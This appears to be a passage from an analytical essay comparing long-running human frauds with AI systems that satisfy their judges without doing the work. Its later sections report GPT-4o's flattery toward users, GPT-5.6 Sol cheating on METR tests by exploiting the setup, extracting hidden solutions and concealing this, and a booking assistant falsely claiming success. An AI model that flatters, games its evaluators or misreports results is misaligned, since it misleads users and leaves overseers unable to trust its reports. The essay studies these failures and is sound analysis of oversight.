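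Levelt (2013), who chaired the coordinating committee, counts 55 fraudulent publications among the 137 that the committees examined, and another 10 with serious evidence of fraud. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) lists 11 with serious evidence of fraud, the earliest from 1996.

### Wirecard's bank balances

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after executives admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported assets probably never existed (Bloomberg Law, *German ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*, 2021). EY, which could ask banks to confirm balances, audited its accounts, and the financial regulator BaFin supervised the market in its shares. The parliamentary inquiry's account of public doubts begins in April 2015, five years before the insolvency, according to a 2021 paper from the German parliament's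 research service.

EY nevertheless approved the accounts year after year, according to the Daily Herald. Florian Toncar, an opposition member of the inquiry, said that prosecutors and BaFin "actively intervened on the wrong side", referring to efforts to prosecute journalists who had reported the allegations. He also said, according to Bloomberg, that Commerzbank had handed over evidence of more than 300 possible money laundering cases and that nobody had followed it up.

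These are politicians' judgments. Toncar belonged to an opposition party, and the lawmaker who said EY "could and should have noticed" was defending the finance minister against the other parties. The sequence of events is less disputed. The missing money was supposed to be in accounts at two Philippine banks, and in June 2020 both banks said the documents showing it were false. Journalists reported at the time that in earlier years EY had relied on papers from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

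### The cases compared

| Case | Who could have checked | False evidence | Duration | Warnings without effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Coauthors, managers, reviewers | Copied or invented curves | About four years at most | Failed replications, faults that managers put down to sloppiness | Readers compared graphs |
| Madoff | SEC examiners and investigators | Records of trades that never took place | At least 16 years | Six complaints, two articles, two damaging replies from outsiders | His confession |
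| Stapel | Coauthors, students, reviewers, university | Invented data sets | At least 7 years, perhaps 15 | Doubts from three junior researchers and two professors | Months of observation by three juniors |
| Wirecard | Auditor, regulator, prosecutors | Bank balances | At least five years of public doubt | Press reports, a bank's evidence | Banks disowned the documents |

The table supports two opposite lessons. One is that ordinary people can deceive expert judges for years, so a capable AI system should be able to do so easily. The other is that a simple independent check exposes a falsehood immediately, so overseers mostly need to make one.

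### Were the judges experts?

The first lesson is strongest for Schön and Stapel, because specialists in their own fields believed them. It is weaker for Madoff, because the SEC had authority over him but little relevant skill. Kotz describes the SEC teams as relatively inexperienced, and a later review by the SEC Office of Inspector General found that enforcement staff had trouble understanding key parts of Madoff's operations. Several private firms that could not compel him to disclose anything looked at the same warning signs and decided not to trust him, because they understood options trading well enough to see that his could not work.

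Even the specialists' expertise did not cover what Schön and Stapel falsified. A psychologist can assess whether an effect is plausible and whether the statistics are right, but those skills don't help determine whether a school received a questionnaire, which anyone could have checked by telephone.

### A cheap check that nobody made

The second lesson fits Schön and Wirecard, because a comparison of graphs largely exposed Schön's fraud and a question to a bank largely exposed Wirecard's. Only half of it fits Madoff's case. A single phone call or letter would have verified his claims, Senator Christopher Dodd said at the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). But SEC staff twice received an outside answer that contradicted Madoff, and his fraud continued both times. So an independent check protects a judge only if the judge treats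 a bad result as decisive.

Exposing Stapel also took three people months of work, and they depended on the department he dominated. Their check still took much less work than repeating all his studies, which a conventional scientific test would have required.

The Schön case shows how much the choice of check matters. Replication was slow, and failed attempts proved little because a physicist who could not reproduce the result might simply lack the skill. Comparing two graphs took minutes, and matching noise has no innocent physical explanation. A false claim can therefore be hard to refute by testing it directly but easy to refute from traces of how it was fabricated. The overseer has to know where to look, though, and a fraudster who generated fresh noise for every curve would not have left this trace.

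Overseers also had little reason to look for fraud. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, argues that reviewers missed Stapel's fraud because fraud is extremely rare, they saw his papers one at a time and his effects were plausible. It adds that the investigating committees knew about the fraud before they started reading, so the discrepancies looked obvious to them.

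Arithmetic supports the point about rarity. Suppose that one fund in 1,000 is a fraud, and that suspiciously steady returns occur in half of the frauds and 1% of the honest funds. A complaint based on steady returns will then be right about one time in 21. An examiner who doubts such a complaint will usually be correct, but still has good reason to make a phone call to check it, since 21 calls would find one fraud on average.

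Like critics in a debate, Markopolos and the others who complained named specific flaws, several of which the SEC, as judge, could have confirmed. Senator Richard Shelby noted at the hearing that Madoff nevertheless received more deference than the people who reported him. The SEC asked Madoff for his side and accepted even implausible answers, but it turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. Formal debate would have removed part of this imbalance by giving both sides the same chance to speak, but it would not have removed the SEC's respect for a famous name.

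### How the deceivers escaped the burden of consistency

These four frauds spanned many papers and many years. The deceivers avoided most of the work of keeping a false story consistent for that long by limiting what was false and controlling who could see it.

Stapel invented only the data. His hypotheses, questionnaires and coauthors were real, and the numbers he supplied were analyzed honestly. The data had to fit the hypothesis and look like human answers, and there were no real participants whose answers could contradict them. His collaborators did the rest to make the paper coherent, without knowing the data were fake.

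Of the thirteen Groningen doctoral theses, the committee there had no reservations about six, in which Stapel was a supervisor only on paper or the student had managed all the data from start to finish. It had doubts about the other seven. Because the committee judged the theses by who controlled the data, this split does not independently prove where fraud occurred, but it does show which work an outsider could still trust.

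Schön had more to keep consistent because his evidence was public. Twenty-five papers form 300 pairs, and a curve reused in any pair could expose him. A reviewer who saw only one manuscript could not compare any pairs, but readers with access to the journals could compare them all, and a few eventually did. He could have avoided detection this way by inventing new curves each time, with slightly more effort, so carelessness was part of what exposed him.

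Madoff hardly had to keep his story consistent, because examiners who caught him in contradictions either ignored them or asked him to explain. He survived because the SEC took its evidence mainly from him, rather than from DTC, the exchanges and his supposed trading partners, whose answers he could not control. One of the SEC's senior examiners told investigators that a person who is stealing money will not hesitate to fake records, so only outside verification counts (Insurance Journal, 2009).

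Madoff passed three examinations and two investigations, and he told hesitant investors so. They took the absence of findings as evidence of honesty, so some invested. But five checks that all rely on the suspect's own records are closer to one check than to five, as were the five full marks from the Olympiad grader.

An AI system can control evidence in the same way when it both does a task and reports the result. The booking assistant that learned to claim false successes was the only party that saw the error message. A developer can remove that advantage by reading the tool's log directly, just as the SEC could have asked DTC. This does not help when the only evidence is the system's own reasoning, or when nobody outside the system can tell what a correct log would look like.

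### The frauds nobody has found

All four frauds are known because they were exposed, so they cannot show how often fraud succeeds. A deceiver who never reused a curve or never ran short of cash may have gone undetected. If so, the known cases make overseers look better at detecting fraud than they are.

Selection also works in the other direction. Long frauds prompt public inquiries, while short ones leave little record. Suppose that overseers caught a third of the surviving frauds every year. The average fraud would last about three years, but roughly one in 660 would last more than 16 years, as Madoff's did, and those would be famous. His case alone therefore does not show that the typical overseer is weak.

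The type of claim probably affects how long a fraud lasts. Schön announced extraordinary results, which led other laboratories to try to reproduce them, and his fraud lasted at most about four years. Stapel reported effects that surprised few people, and his lasted at least seven. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but extraordinary claims plausibly attract more checking, which suggests that modest falsehoods on questions of little interest are the least likely to be caught.

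Inquiries into fraud usually examine only reported papers or a small sample. The committees on Stapel went through everything he had published and wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had done this to a fraudster before. They found fraud in 40% of his publications (55 of 137) and serious evidence of it in a further 7%, much of which a narrower inquiry would have missed. The same method cannot be applied to people whom nobody suspects, so it measures the extent of one exposed fraud, not how common fraud is. The committee on Schön examined 24 selected allegations, which leaves open how much of his remaining work was sound.

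The cases are also weak evidence about whether being convincing was easier than being correct, because they leave out honest work. To estimate the false positive rate, one would need to know how many false papers or funds overseers rejected, and failed attempts rarely leave a record. To compare the effort involved, one would also need to know how much effort honest physicists spent on real discoveries of the same importance. For Schön's most spectacular claims, fraud was probably much easier, since copying a curve took minutes and Natelson's months of honest work produced no superconducting polythiophene.

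Schön and Stapel lost their careers over their frauds, and this risk presumably deters many researchers who could fool their reviewers. A generator in training has no such deterrent. If its false proof fails, it loses one reward and can try again. The rarity of fraud among scientists is therefore a poor guide to how often training would find a convincing falsehood.

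## What has been seen in deployed AI systems

Researchers ran the training experiments to see whether a model would learn to exploit its judge. Developers and evaluators have also encountered this problem during other work, such as updating ChatGPT, measuring a new model's abilities, giving AI agents research projects and publishing AI-written proofs. Some of these systems had not yet been released publicly, but none were built to study deception.

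### Flattery that users rated highly

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within about a week because of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI called the updated model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

In a follow-up post, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

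When a system is trained on a mixture of rewards, a small change in their weights can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips when the ratings pass about 43% of the total, even though the individual scores stay the same.

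OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, missed the problem, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Testers had instructions to check tone and style but not sycophancy, though some said the model seemed slightly "off". In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the good results persuaded the company to go ahead.

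The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to please users will get good ratings from them. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

In this case, training on approval went wrong in a product with real users, as it had with simulated users in the booking experiment, but it is less clear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Flattery is also a form of sophistry that is not necessarily false, and complaints about tone are not evidence of whether the model's factual answers got worse.

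In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would give users time to notice some bad advice, but they would still be the judges and may never trace a bad outcome back to the advice.

### One test, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the model's release. METR's tasks, mostly in software, come with estimates of how long they take a skilled person. Longer tasks are usually harder for a model, and METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

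GPT-5.6 Sol often scored on software tests without doing the task. It exploited faults in the testing setup, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated. METR (2026) therefore calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

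| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is below 20 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If it drops the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% (three out of six) and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. With Sol, dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so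 the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That estimate would be too low if Sol cheated on some tasks it could have solved, and too high if some cheating went undetected. The highest number is at least 24 times the lowest, and it measures how well Sol can get past the scorer.

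This is the clearest case outside the laboratory of a capable system passing a judge without doing the task. It does not show that cheating was easier than solving the tasks, because METR could not tell which ones Sol would have solved if cheating had been impossible. The scorer was also a program, not a person. METR caught the cheating with help that few judges have, including the raw text of Sol's reasoning. A buyer who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

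### Research graded by people who had done it

A program can score most software tasks, but only expert readers can judge open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders over the usual anonymous conference reviewers because they consider peer review overstretched, erratic and often poor.

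The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers rejected both results. Agents get constant feedback on engineering, since code either runs or crashes, but they get no such feedback on whether an experiment answers the research question. An agent can therefore finish work that looks complete but doesn't answer the question.

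These judges were unusually hard to fool because they had worked on the same question. They may also have been unusually strict, since researchers who have spent months on one approach could undervalue another. Two papers are too few to separate these effects. The study also does not show whether the agents' results would have convinced readers who knew less.

Sending fabricated AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers would address that point, but the share accepted would mean little without the share of sound papers accepted. If reviewers accepted 20% of fabricated papers and 30% of sound ones, acceptance would multiply the odds that a paper is sound by only 1.5. The same 20% would be less worrying if reviewers accepted 90% of sound papers, because acceptance would then multiply the odds by 4.5.

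### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, someone writes a mathematical theorem and its proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. A persuasive style cannot influence the kernel, and apart from bugs, it practically never accepts an invalid proof of the theorem as written.

Lean's guarantee covers only the theorem as written, which may not match the claim in the paper. A proof can also rely on added axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, discusses both problems. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, but a person has to check that the theorem matches the claim. For instance, when Lean subtracts 5 from 3 as natural numbers, the answer is 0, so a formula containing a subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects. And if a theorem's conditions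 contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

If a generator wrote both the formal theorem and its proof, and was rewarded in training whenever Lean accepted the proof, it could learn to state an easier theorem that resembles the hard one. It couldn't do this if a person set the formal theorem in advance.

| Question | Lean | Expert reader |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Yes, for the formal version | Usually, but readers miss errors |
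| Does the formal theorem match the paper's claim? | Cannot tell | Can tell by comparing the two |
| Is the result new or important? | Cannot tell | Can judge, though experts disagree |
| Can other people understand and use the proof? | Cannot tell | Yes |

Formal checking also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains mathematics benchmarks, gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. A judge who accepted only proofs in Lean would therefore reject many correct ones.

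OpenAI has published results with and without this check. The ten proofs in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, all had Lean versions, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Zvi Mowshowitz still warned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that having Lean proofs did not mean all ten proved what they claimed, though he thought it looked good so far. Most of the main results in the October release of 722 manuscripts had no Lean version.

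### Mathematicians as judges

An earlier, smaller test shows how expert opinion can shift. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge whose authors had already found solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably right after hearing from experts, but the experts had judged another proof incorrect that OpenAI had been confident about. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several solutions to the challenge that had looked credible at first.

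Even finding out what to check in the October manuscripts takes work. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo called it overwhelming just to go through the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the work.

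Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Lean catches sign errors like the one behind the three withdrawals once someone has formalized the proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding that error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts.

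In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the high-profile results, and it called at least one of them a serious hallucination. Neither judgement shows that a proof is wrong.

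This is almost the reverse of sophistry. A generator trained to win over mathematicians would presumably have learned to write clearly, or at least to seem clear. These manuscripts look more like the output of the OpenAI prover described earlier, whose solutions became unintelligible when researchers trained it only to be correct. The release is therefore weak evidence that persuasion is replacing correctness in mathematics, and better evidence that a correct proof can fail to convince a judge.

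### Missing denominators

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised 14, which together make up 2.4%. But the error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the manuscripts an expert had read closely by then. If experts had closely read 100, the 17 would be 17% of those read. Human-written preprints contain errors too, so a fair comparison would also need a set of them that experts had checked just as closely.

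The number of failed attempts also matters. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model wrote a proof for every problem, only 300 proofs were right, and OpenAI's checks passed 90% of the right proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then publish 270 right proofs and 74 wrong ones, so more than a fifth would be wrong even though the checks rejected nearly all the wrong proofs. A model that reported that it could not solve most of the problems would produce far fewer errors.

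The GPT-4o and Sol cases have no control group either. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, and METR tested Sol as a finished model, so it could not determine what in Sol's training led to the cheating.

Like the human frauds, all of these cases became known because the behaviour was noticeable. Users recognised the flattery in GPT-4o because it was crude. A model that was only slightly too agreeable would have pleased the same users in the same A/B test and might have drawn no complaints. Most of the 722 manuscripts have drawn no specific objection, but so few people have read them that this is little evidence they are correct.
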